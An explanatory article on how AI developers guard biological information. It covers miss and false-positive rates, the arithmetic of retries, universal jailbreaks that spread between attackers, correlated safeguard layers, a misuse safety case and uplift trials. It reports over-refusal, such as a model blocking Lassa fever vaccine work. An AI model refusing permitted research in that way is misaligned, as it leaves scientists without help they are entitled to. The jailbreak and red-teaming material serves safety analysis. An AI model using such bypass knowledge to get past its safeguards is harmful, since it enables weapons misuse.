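# Safeguards for Biological Information: Near-Perfection and Acceptable Failure Rates

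## Biological information, its safeguards, and what counts as a failure

Safeguards for biological information are measures that keep knowledge useful for building a biological weapon away from people who might build one. Scientists and governments have argued about such measures for decades, mostly over experiments and whether to publish them. Since 2025 much of the argument has been about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can explain published biology to anyone who asks and help with a project over weeks. The companies that build them want to give that help to doctors and vaccine makers but withhold it from would-be attackers, who may ask much the same questions.

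In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be good enough for such a safeguard. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A month earlier Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had acknowledged in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that no automated filter is perfect. Whether the two statements conflict depends on what counts as a failure, and people in this debate use the word for at least four different things.

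### Knowledge with two uses

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The measles vaccine, for example, contains a live, weakened form of the measles virus, so its manufacturer has to know how to grow the virus it protects against. Removing that knowledge from textbooks would also remove knowledge needed to make the vaccine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, says more generally in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine.

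In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because just knowing that fission could drive a bomb may be enough to guide a capable developer. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary has to search through a huge number of possible ways to do harm, so anyone who narrows the search helps him.

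The attention hazard matters a good deal for AI, because a model that sorts good material from bad adds something even when every sentence of its answer is public. A common defence of an answer is that the same facts are on the internet, and they may well be. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is also full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help a reader who gets stuck.

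In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) applied Bostrom's idea to biology and concluded that there are no "bright lines" around a set of purely harmful facts. An ordinary finding about how a drug works could help someone defeat the drug, while an alarming finding could prompt the work that removes the danger. They compare information to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. The risk also depends on who might misuse the information. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, publishing an easily rediscovered fact adds little risk, because they have it or soon will. If there are many unskilled ones, finding the same fact may be a step that most of them would never manage alone. A simple filter does little more than enforce a list of forbidden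 topics, which doesn't account for the missing pieces or the likely attackers.

### What is supposed to make biology different

People who want stricter rules for biology than for other hazardous subjects usually rely on three claims.

Anthropic's first reason for concentrating on biology is that the effects of an attack with a virus could spread far beyond the initial target, unlike those of weapons with local effects. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) adds that there may be little chance to stop a large outbreak once it has begun. People disagree about how much of biology this concern covers and how likely such an event is. Toxins do not spread from person to person, and Lewis and colleagues judged that one newly reported toxin would at worst be a weapon of terror, well short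 of a global catastrophe. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on the level of risk that AI poses in biology. Anthropic says that its own staff debate the size of the risk.

Released information cannot be recalled the way a faulty car can. Pannu and colleagues describe dangerous information from an AI model as a lasting blueprint, open to any person or country that ignores the rules on biological materials. Some who accept this think it matters less. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the US think tank, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. The strength of tacit knowledge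 as a barrier is disputed. In a 2024 pilot with eight participants, Anthropic found that people with only the internet did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks, and it saw no added benefit from its model. The pilot was too small and its tasks too basic to settle much either way.

Lewis and colleagues raise a different objection, that secrecy also causes harm. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no antitoxin worked against it. This limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins.

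The last claim is that defence moves more slowly than attack. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, calls present outbreak detection "too reactive". In response, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes AI models that monitor genomic data for unusual patterns, predict how an outbreak will develop and help design treatments. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* cites Sandbrink, Hendrycks and Buterin for the wider view that steering technology carefully could make the world more secure. These replies are mostly about what defenders could build, so the Belfer Center can still be right about present detection, though the gap may not last.

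Of the three claims, the one about recall bears most directly on failure rates. If a company could take an answer back, it could tolerate an occasional wrong one and correct it later.

### The kinds of safeguard

RAND (2026) concluded that no single safeguard can prevent someone from using AI to help build a biological weapon, and developers do not rely on one. The main kinds are these:

- Refusal training. The developer trains the model on examples until it declines dangerous requests. For dual-use requests from the general public, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a middle course in which the model gives high-level explanation and leaves out the step-by-step detail.
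- Classifiers. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and a middle group that could be permissible but touches on the threat.
- Account monitoring and bans. Automated systems and human reviewers look at what a user has done over time, and the company can suspend the account or, in extreme cases, tell the police. Monitoring that runs after the conversation can be more accurate than a live classifier, Anthropic says, but it cannot stop the answer.
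- Verified access. Vetted people or institutions receive capabilities that the company blocks for everyone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such programmes.
- Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model does not learn it in the first place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that this can also remove knowledge that vaccine research needs, and that a model may infer some of the missing material from harmless data.
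- Checks outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify the customer. In July 2025 the Forum noted that no law required this; Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* has since listed a report in *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

The first four kinds depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Guerra's team at RAND found that removing the safeguards from several of these was cheap and almost trivial. For such models, the last two kinds provide most of the protection.

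The case for layers depends on their failing independently, an assumption the Forum states explicitly. If whatever defeats the refusal training also tends to defeat the classifier, two layers may protect little better than one.

### Misses and false positives

A safeguard that sorts requests can go wrong in two ways.

| | The request is dangerous | The request is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard blocks it | Correct block | False positive |
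| The safeguard lets it through | Miss (false negative) | Correct pass |

The miss rate is the share of dangerous requests that get through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. The two rates have different denominators, which makes them easy to misread side by side. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and both rates are 1%. The safeguard then misses one dangerous request and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, even though it classifies 99% of each kind correctly.

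*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) calls the two errors under-refusal and over-refusal and attributes both to dual use. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes a case of over-refusal in which a scientist responding to the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines ran into a model's biology restrictions. Anthropic regards some errors of this kind as inevitable in any classifier.

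Using the table requires knowing which column a request belongs in, which is often unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts over five cases of biological misuse. One of them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, involved a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning virus experiments. Anthropic called the work clearly dual-use, since the results could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one. Two honest reviewers could put many of those messages in different columns. RAND also notes that activity can look harmless piece by piece and form a clear warning sign only when someone views the pieces together. Any published miss rate therefore depends on who labelled the test requests and whether they labelled single messages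 or whole conversations.

### Four events that people call a failure

The smallest failure is a miss, in which the model gives one dangerous answer. Anthropic says a single answer often matters little. The experts it consulted thought that most of the danger lies in help with long processes that need repeated interaction, so the company does not aim its measures at single, commonly available facts, though the measures often block those too.

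Failure can also mean that someone finds a single bypass. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across most of the dangerous questions in a domain. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks that still produce detailed and accurate answers, because some bypasses damage the model's abilities so much that the answers are of little use. Most public evidence about bypasses comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a safeguard with the developer's permission to measure its strength. Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before the May 2025 launch, and the company says it identified effective fixes. A bypass does no harm if a tester reports it and the company closes it, but attackers who find it first can share it for others to use.

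Failure can also mean that one attacker gets all the help he needs from the system. A miss can fall far short of this, since the company may notice the account and close it after the first few answers. Heidecke had this in mind when he told Axios that human monitoring must quickly catch whatever automated detection misses.

The gravest failure is a single successful attack. An attacker who has all the information he needs still has to obtain materials, make the agent, test it and release it, and he can fail or get caught at each step. OpenAI counts access to laboratories and materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. Some attacks might also succeed without help from the model, and those would not show whether its safeguards work.

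The four can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. In one year, 1,000 would-be attackers each send a system 100 dangerous requests, and each needs 20 particular answers. An attacker who gets all 20 has a one-in-50 chance of carrying out an attack. Twenty teams of testers also try to find a universal jailbreak. A leaky filter lets 1,000 answers through, scattered over many accounts, and only two attackers collect all 20 before the company bans them. A brittle filter lets only 100 answers through, but they all go to five attackers who share one bypass and each get all 20.

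| Event | Leaky filter | Brittle filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer given, per dangerous request | 1% | 0.1% |
| Bypass found, per testing team | 4 in 20 (20%) | 1 in 20 (5%) |
| Attacker fully served, per attacker | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) | 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Successful attack with the model's help, per attacker | 0.004% | 0.01% |

The leaky filter fails one time in five or one time in 25,000, depending on the row of the table. Different rows can also rank the two filters differently. The brittle filter's owner could truthfully advertise a miss rate one-tenth of the leaky filter's and a better result in testing, even though the brittle filter gives two and a half times as many attackers everything they seek.

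Heidecke did not say which row his one in 100,000 belonged to. His remark about human monitoring suggests that he was judging the whole system by whether harm follows, since he allowed for misses that people catch in time. It is sensible to define near-perfection the same way. A safeguard is near-perfect if it fails so rarely that the added risk it leaves stays below a stated risk threshold, a level of risk above which the activity may not go ahead. Whether a given miss rate meets that standard depends partly on who can use the model. One in 100,000 might be low enough for a model used by a handful of vetted laboratories but much too high for one open to anyone.

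## Why a low failure rate per query may not be enough

The number of people who can use a model matters because small chances add up. Suppose one dangerous request in 100,000 gets through. A vetted laboratory that makes ten such requests a year will probably never see a failure, but a public service that receives ten million of them should expect about 100. People who worry about AI and biological weapons have built an argument on this:

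1. People will make many dangerous requests of AI models.
2. Each of those requests has some small chance, p, of getting through.
3. Some failures could contribute to a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
4. So even a small p can leave an unacceptable total risk.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* starts from the number of users. A few hundred virologists from top programmes have the relevant skills and have not wanted to cause a pandemic. If chatbots gave those skills to hundreds of millions of people, the chance of a deliberate release would, on this view, grow "by orders of magnitude". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, focuses on motive. He grants that the wish to kill as many people as possible may be extremely rare, but writes that "it only has to materialize once".

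Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that failures too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use, because developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions a day. Where the stakes are high, they write, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". OpenAI says it is acting early because it does not think it acceptable "to wait and see" whether a biological event occurs before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

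A small failure rate per query, p, can leave too much risk, but whether it does depends largely on how attackers try to get the information they need.

### Retries, and attackers who need many answers

Suppose an attacker asks a dangerous question, the model refuses, and he rewords it. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent (the result of one tells you nothing about the next), he fails at all of m tries with probability (1 − p)^m. His chance of getting the answer at least once is therefore

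q = 1 − (1 − p)^m

Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told the Wall Street Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user, according to Digital Trends.

But an attacker usually needs more than one answer. If he needs k separate answers and gets each one independently with probability q, he gets all of them with probability q^k. Needing many answers therefore lowers his chance of success, although retries raise it.

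Suppose a hypothetical attacker needs 20 answers (k = 20) and tries each question up to 50 times (m = 50). If p is 5%, he fails at all 50 tries on a given question about 8% of the time, so he has a 92% chance of getting each answer and a chance of 0.92^20, or about 20%, of getting all 20. If ten such attackers try, the chance that at least one gets all 20 answers is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 90%. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests would then be close to useless against a small group of patient people.

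If the filter were ten times better, so that p is 0.5%, the attacker would still have a 22% chance of getting any given answer, but his chance of getting all 20 would fall to about one in ten trillion. Even among a million such attackers, it is very unlikely that anyone would succeed. If real attackers were like this, the argument from many queries would fail. A filter with 500 times the "one in 100,000" failure rate that Johannes Heidecke called insufficient would be near-perfect against anyone who needed the full set.

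Treating the number of answers an attacker needs, k, as fixed is a questionable simplification, because a model can lower k by volunteering information the attacker didn't know to ask for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, found this when he tested a chatbot. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the New York Times, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

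The probability of failure, p, also varies between real queries. Jones and colleagues gave each query its own probability, p_i, and calculated the chance of at least one failure as one minus the product of (1 − p_i) over all queries. Much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the average can be misleading. If 100 queries each have a 0.5% chance of getting through, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. If 99 of them have no chance and the last has a 50% chance, the average is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one gets through is 50%. Anyone who finds a query that gets through can also use it again.

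The method uses this pattern to forecast the worst queries in a large deployment from a small test. On Claude models from 2024, 86% of its forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful to a developer, but the method models attackers who do not adapt to refusals, and the attackers who matter most would probably adapt.

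### When one bypass serves every question

The figure of one in ten trillion assumes that the attacker must get past the safeguards separately for each of the 20 answers. If a universal jailbreak that gets him the first answer also gets him the other 19, his chance of getting all 20 equals his chance of getting one. At p = 0.5%, that chance is 22% with 50 tries, and above 99% if he spends his whole budget of 1,000 tries looking for the jailbreak.

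| | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One answer within 50 tries | 92% | 22% |
| All 20 answers, independent failures | 20% | about 1 in 10^13 |
| All 20 answers, one bypass serves every question | 92% | 22% |
| At least one of ten attackers gets all 20, independent failures | 90% | about 1 in 10^12 |
| At least one of ten attackers gets all 20, one bypass serves every question | over 99.9% | 92% |

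The rows for a shared bypass are too pessimistic in one respect, because most inputs that get a single answer are not universal. A mixed case is more realistic. Let s be the chance that an attacker finds or receives a universal jailbreak, and assume that failures are independent otherwise. His chance of getting everything is then s + (1 − s)q^k. At p = 0.5%, the second term is so small that the total is practically s. If s is 1%, his chance is 1%, about a hundred billion times the figure for independent failures. Halving s would halve the risk, while halving p would have no measurable effect. Correlation between failures can therefore matter much more than their average rate, which is why Anthropic's particular concern with universal jailbreaks makes sense.

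Correlation helps an attacker who needs several things all to go right, but it hurts one who needs only one of several tries to work. If the model treats every rewording of a question alike, 50 tries are no more likely to succeed than one, and q falls to p. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes this in computer security, where the copies of an automated attack tend to all fail or all succeed. He worries that AI could make attempts more varied and that attackers could learn from each failure. An attacker who learns does better than the formula for q suggests, because his p rises over successive tries.

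Defenders who stack safeguards rely on the same multiplication, since the case for layers assumes that they fail independently. Lohn shows that if this assumption held, the chance of at least one of N independent attempts getting past all n layers would be 1 − (1 − p^n)^N, where p is the probability that each layer fails. Ten weak layers, each failing 43% of the time, would hold the chance of a breach to about 0.1% against five attempts. By the same formula, adding 17 more such layers would do the same against five million attempts.

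AI developers do not have 27 layers, and nobody has shown that the ones they have are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the chance that two layers miss the same request as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Take two layers that each miss 1% of dangerous requests. With no correlation, both miss one request in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss about one in 200. The second layer should have cut the misses a hundredfold and has merely halved them. That is still worth having, but a developer who multiplied the two rates would be wrong by a factor of 50.

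Alotaibi and Ahmed report that no one had measured whether any pair of language-model safeguards fails on different inputs. In their tests on two open-weight models from 2023, the safeguards did not fail independently. Much of the overlap in failures arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a more encouraging result from a newer system, in which a probe of the model's internal activity and a separate classifier each caught things the other missed. Developers can therefore build layers that catch some of each other's misses, but this is a much weaker property than failing independently.

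A jailbreak found by one attacker can also spread to others. Suppose ten attackers each have a 22% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, about two will succeed on average, but if the first to find one shares it, there is a 92% chance that all ten will have it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates a jailbreak becoming public. It assumes that the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards, including for users already partway through a misuse attempt, and that the release does not change how often people attempt misuse.

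That assumption is optimistic because a working bypass could draw in people who had given up or never tried. Lohn expects attackers to be reluctant to share bypasses widely, since defenders may be listening and will fix any they learn of. The harm from a leaked bypass therefore depends on how quickly the company learns of it.

### The choice of denominator

The first premise is that there will be many dangerous requests. A model's total traffic may be weak evidence for this, even though it can imply a large number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures as Q × p, where Q is the number of queries and p is the failure rate per query. With a billion queries a day and a failure rate of one in 100,000, this gives 10,000 failures a day.

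For biological misuse, multiplying a miss rate by total traffic overstates the number of misses, because nearly all of those billion queries are harmless and a harmless query cannot produce a miss. If one query in a million is dangerous, there are 1,000 dangerous queries a day, and the same failure rate gives one miss about every 100 days. The formula works as long as Q counts the same kind of query that p describes.

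Measuring failures per dangerous request is better than measuring them per query, but it still treats requests as unrelated. A thousand questions from one person with a plan pose a very different risk from the same number spread across a thousand curious people. For preventing an attack, the most informative measure is the chance that one determined person gets everything he needs within, say, a year, counting all his retries, accounts and choices of model. Total traffic still matters indirectly, because a larger public probably includes more attackers.

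It is also useful to measure failures against the effort needed to find them. In one round of red-teaming, Anthropic found a single high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That is a lower rate than one in 100,000, but it is also one vulnerability in about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's full-time work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak in each model. The money or time needed to break a safeguard is a better guide to whom it will stop than the failure rate per attempt, because attackers can automate their attempts cheaply.

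### How many attackers there are, and how often they can try

Very few people have ever used a biological weapon. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. This record counts against the estimate in AI Frontiers, which goes from hundreds of virologists to hundreds of millions of users as if the number of people with the skill were enough to determine the risk.

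Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his view. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and could take months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. He replies that skill and malice have so far tended not to go together. Someone able to release a plague has usually had a long education and a career to lose, and AI could give the ability to people with neither. If he is right, we can infer little from the good behaviour of trained biologists about the people who would gain most from a chatbot's help. He also points to ideological terrorists, who have been willing to spend years on an attack.

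Evidence about present demand is thin. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025, though some of them must have been merely curious. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists whose research could have supported weapons work. That does not mean they intended an attack. University of Cambridge research described in the Irish Times found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. So at least one violent group has used AI for weapons engineering, though not for biology.

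The objection weakens the first premise, but the argument can still hold when there are few attackers. In the worked case at p = 5%, a single attacker had a 20% chance of getting everything, and ten attackers had a 90% chance that at least one of them would. When attackers are few, the total risk depends mostly on what each can achieve, so each attacker's chance of success deserves more attention than the number of queries.

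Bans reduce both attackers' chances of success. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each refused try carries a 1% chance that the company closes the account for good. The attacker who needs 20 independent answers at p = 5% sees his chance of success drop from 20% to about 1%. For the attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak at p = 0.5%, it drops from 22% to about 18%, because the second attacker makes far fewer tries and the company has fewer chances to catch him. Monitoring therefore works best against scattered failures, which were already the smaller concern.

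An attacker can also come back with new accounts. With five accounts, each allowing 50 new tries, the second attacker's chance of success rises to about 62%. Lohn counts an attacker who returns after detection as an additional attacker. In one of his examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance of at least one breach is just under 5%, and doubling the detection rate to 10% cuts it to about one in 100 million. Better detection can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but Lohn's model assumes that the defender repairs every broken defence after catching someone, and it leaves out sharing between attackers.

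A failure rate per query also describes only one model, but a person seeking biological information can try others. FAR.AI found that safeguards vary greatly by company and warns that attackers stopped by one model could turn to another. The Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. A ban at one company does little if another company's model is nearly as capable and less well guarded, and no single developer can close that gap.

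### Bad answers, and answers that lead nowhere

Anthropic found that some bypasses reduced the model's score on a test of advanced biology, chemistry and physics from 74% to as low as 32%. An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the company's first system of this kind, reports that even high-scoring answers obtained through a bypass were less useful than those of a model without safeguards.

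Errors in the answers compound over a long project, just as refusals do. If each of the 20 answers is right 90% of the time, independently, all 20 are right only 12% of the time. The attacker with a 22% chance of finding a universal jailbreak would then have less than a 3% chance of getting a complete and correct set of answers. Counting only successful bypasses misses this serious point in the defenders' favour.

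Some bypasses damage the model's ability more than others. Anthropic calls this variation concerning because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of that ability. An attacker can also ask again, compare answers, or check them against published work.

The most basic objection is that an attacker who gets answers may still fail to carry out an attack. According to SFist, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that the outputs experts complained of do not enable real-world harm. This objection adds a factor to the arithmetic, c, the chance that an attacker who has all the answers goes on to succeed. If c is one in 1,000, the 90% chance that one of ten attackers gets everything becomes roughly a 0.2% chance of an attack. Whether c is close to that small is an empirical question. A small c lowers every total, but it does not make failures independent, and whether 0.2% is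 tolerable depends on how many people the attack could kill.

### Small chances of very large losses

Expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all outcomes. Suppose that in a given year a model's failures create a 10% chance of an attack that kills ten people and a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million. The small attack contributes one expected death and the large one contributes 1,000. A safeguard that prevented only the small attacks would stop almost every attack but remove only about a thousandth of the expected deaths.

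In such cases, a good record is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a large attack is one in 10,000, the probability of ten years without one is 99.9%. If the chance is one in 1,000, that probability is still about 99%, even though the expected deaths are ten times higher. Ten years without a large attack would therefore do little to distinguish between the two. The scarcity of past attacks is good evidence that attacks are uncommon, but it can't show that the rarest and worst kind is rare enough.

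Amodei thinks attacks probably won't follow as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". He thinks that severity is enough to justify serious measures.

The answer such reasoning gives depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the expected deaths from the large attack fall from 1,000 to ten. Taken without limit, the same reasoning would also justify refusing every question about biology, since any answer has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. But an expected-value calculation also has to include the rare, very large losses that refusals could cause, such as when a blocked request delays a vaccine during a severe natural pandemic.

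## From a failed safeguard to expected deaths

People who want a figure for the risk that a model's failures create split it into parts that they can estimate separately:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × change in the chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attack

If there are two attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the model adds 400 expected deaths a year (2 × 0.02 × 10,000). The increase of two percentage points is the model's uplift. Uplift is the increase rather than the full 3% because some attempts would succeed without the model. A safeguard acts directly only on the uplift, not on the number of attempts or the deaths per success.

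Uplift tends to stay small when a model leaks help with only part of the work and the rest stays hard. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of managing each of four stages (obtaining materials, acquiring the skill, producing the agent and releasing it), which gives about a 0.8% chance of managing all four. A model that doubles the attacker's chance at one stage raises the total to 1.6%, while one that doubles it at all four raises the total to 13%.

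### Measuring a safeguard in attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and colleagues, May 2025) shows how a developer could calculate the uplift that remains once safeguards are in place. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe in a given setting, made by splitting a broad claim into smaller ones and supporting each with evidence. Here the broad claim is that an AI assistant with its safeguards adds less expected harm than a stated threshold. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

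The developer first asks specialists for a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards) and records how many hours each red-teamer needed. This gives a function E(r), the time an attacker must spend on evasion to get r requests answered.

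Repeated account bans would leave red-teamers with less time to look for jailbreaks, so the system instead notifies them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the company's identity checks.

Specialists next estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time t that he invests. They draw one curve for a world without the assistant, p_none(t), and another for an assistant with no safeguards, p_pre(t). If he makes Q requests a week when nothing blocks him, r requests take him r/Q weeks. The curve for the safeguarded assistant, p_post, then follows from the paper's equation 4:

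p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later, and the delay is the time he spends on evasion.

A delay lowers risk only if it makes some people give up. The specialists therefore also estimate f(t), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going. With a attempts a year and damage D per success, the yearly risk in each of the three worlds is

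R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift of the safeguarded assistant is R_post − R_none. The printed equation 2, for R_none, contains p_pre where the paper's own definitions call for p_none. This looks like a slip. Safeguards can only delay success, so the printed version would give every safeguarded assistant an uplift of zero or less.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, anyone who stops early has none, and each success kills 10,000 people.

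| | Weeks needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 100 | 2% | 200 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Assistant with safeguards (30 weeks of evasion) | 50 | 10% | 1,000 |

The assistant adds 3,800 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 800 with them. If evasion took 80 weeks, the assistant would add none, because the attacker would save no time by using it. A breakable safeguard can therefore remove all the uplift, as long as breaking it takes the attacker more time than the assistant saves him. This is an easier standard to meet than never giving a dangerous answer.

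A universal jailbreak stops E(r) from growing with each request. If someone else has published the jailbreak, the attacker spends almost no time getting past the safeguards, and the 50 weeks in the example fall back towards 20.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They concede that some are false but think a developer can choose conservative versions of all six. The most doubtful is probably that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This leaves out cases where the assistant tempts new people to try or makes a successful attack deadlier.

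### How long a developer has to respond

A developer's estimate of E(r) can go out of date after launch, because far more people are then looking for weaknesses. The safety case therefore commits the developer to withholding any assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold, to continuing red-teaming after release, and to bringing the risk back down within a month of seeing it climb towards the threshold, by restricting access if nothing else works.

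Clymer and colleagues used their simulation of a universal jailbreak becoming public to check whether a month is fast enough. Risk rose at once but took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to finish their work. The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so in this simulation the developer would have about two months to notice it.

The three months came from one set of example inputs, and the paper states that the one month is an arbitrary stand-in. It describes the model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The model also doesn't work for every kind of harm. If an attacker needed only a few answers, or could act within days, the damage could come before the developer responded, and the paper leaves such cases to future work. Harms with many possible routes are difficult too, because no set of test requests is likely to represent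 them all.

Conservative inputs protect against some of these errors, but a developer that is too conservative throughout will keep restricting models that pose little risk. The written safety case lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for the uplift model's assumptions and inputs.

### What trials of uplift have found

Experiments could replace some of that judgement, most obviously about the gap between p_none and p_pre. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed studies of AI and biological risk and found many of them "nascent, often speculative in nature". Two larger studies appeared in February 2026, and at first sight they conflict.

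*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real laboratory work. This randomised trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together model the making of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

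Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with the internet alone. With so few successes, the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it about 2.6 times. The team had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

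In a post-hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that access to the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A post-hoc estimate deserves less trust than an outcome registered in advance, but the other measures also mostly favor the AI group. A larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Most likely, the models helped a little and the trial was too small to show it in the main outcome.

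In Clymer's terms, the trial compared p_pre with p_none at a single point, after about 156 hours of work. It gives no direct evidence about an attacker who keeps going for a year. The six days still matter, because in that framework a model adds risk by saving time.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several language models from the first half of 2025. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without and 22% for expert virologists.

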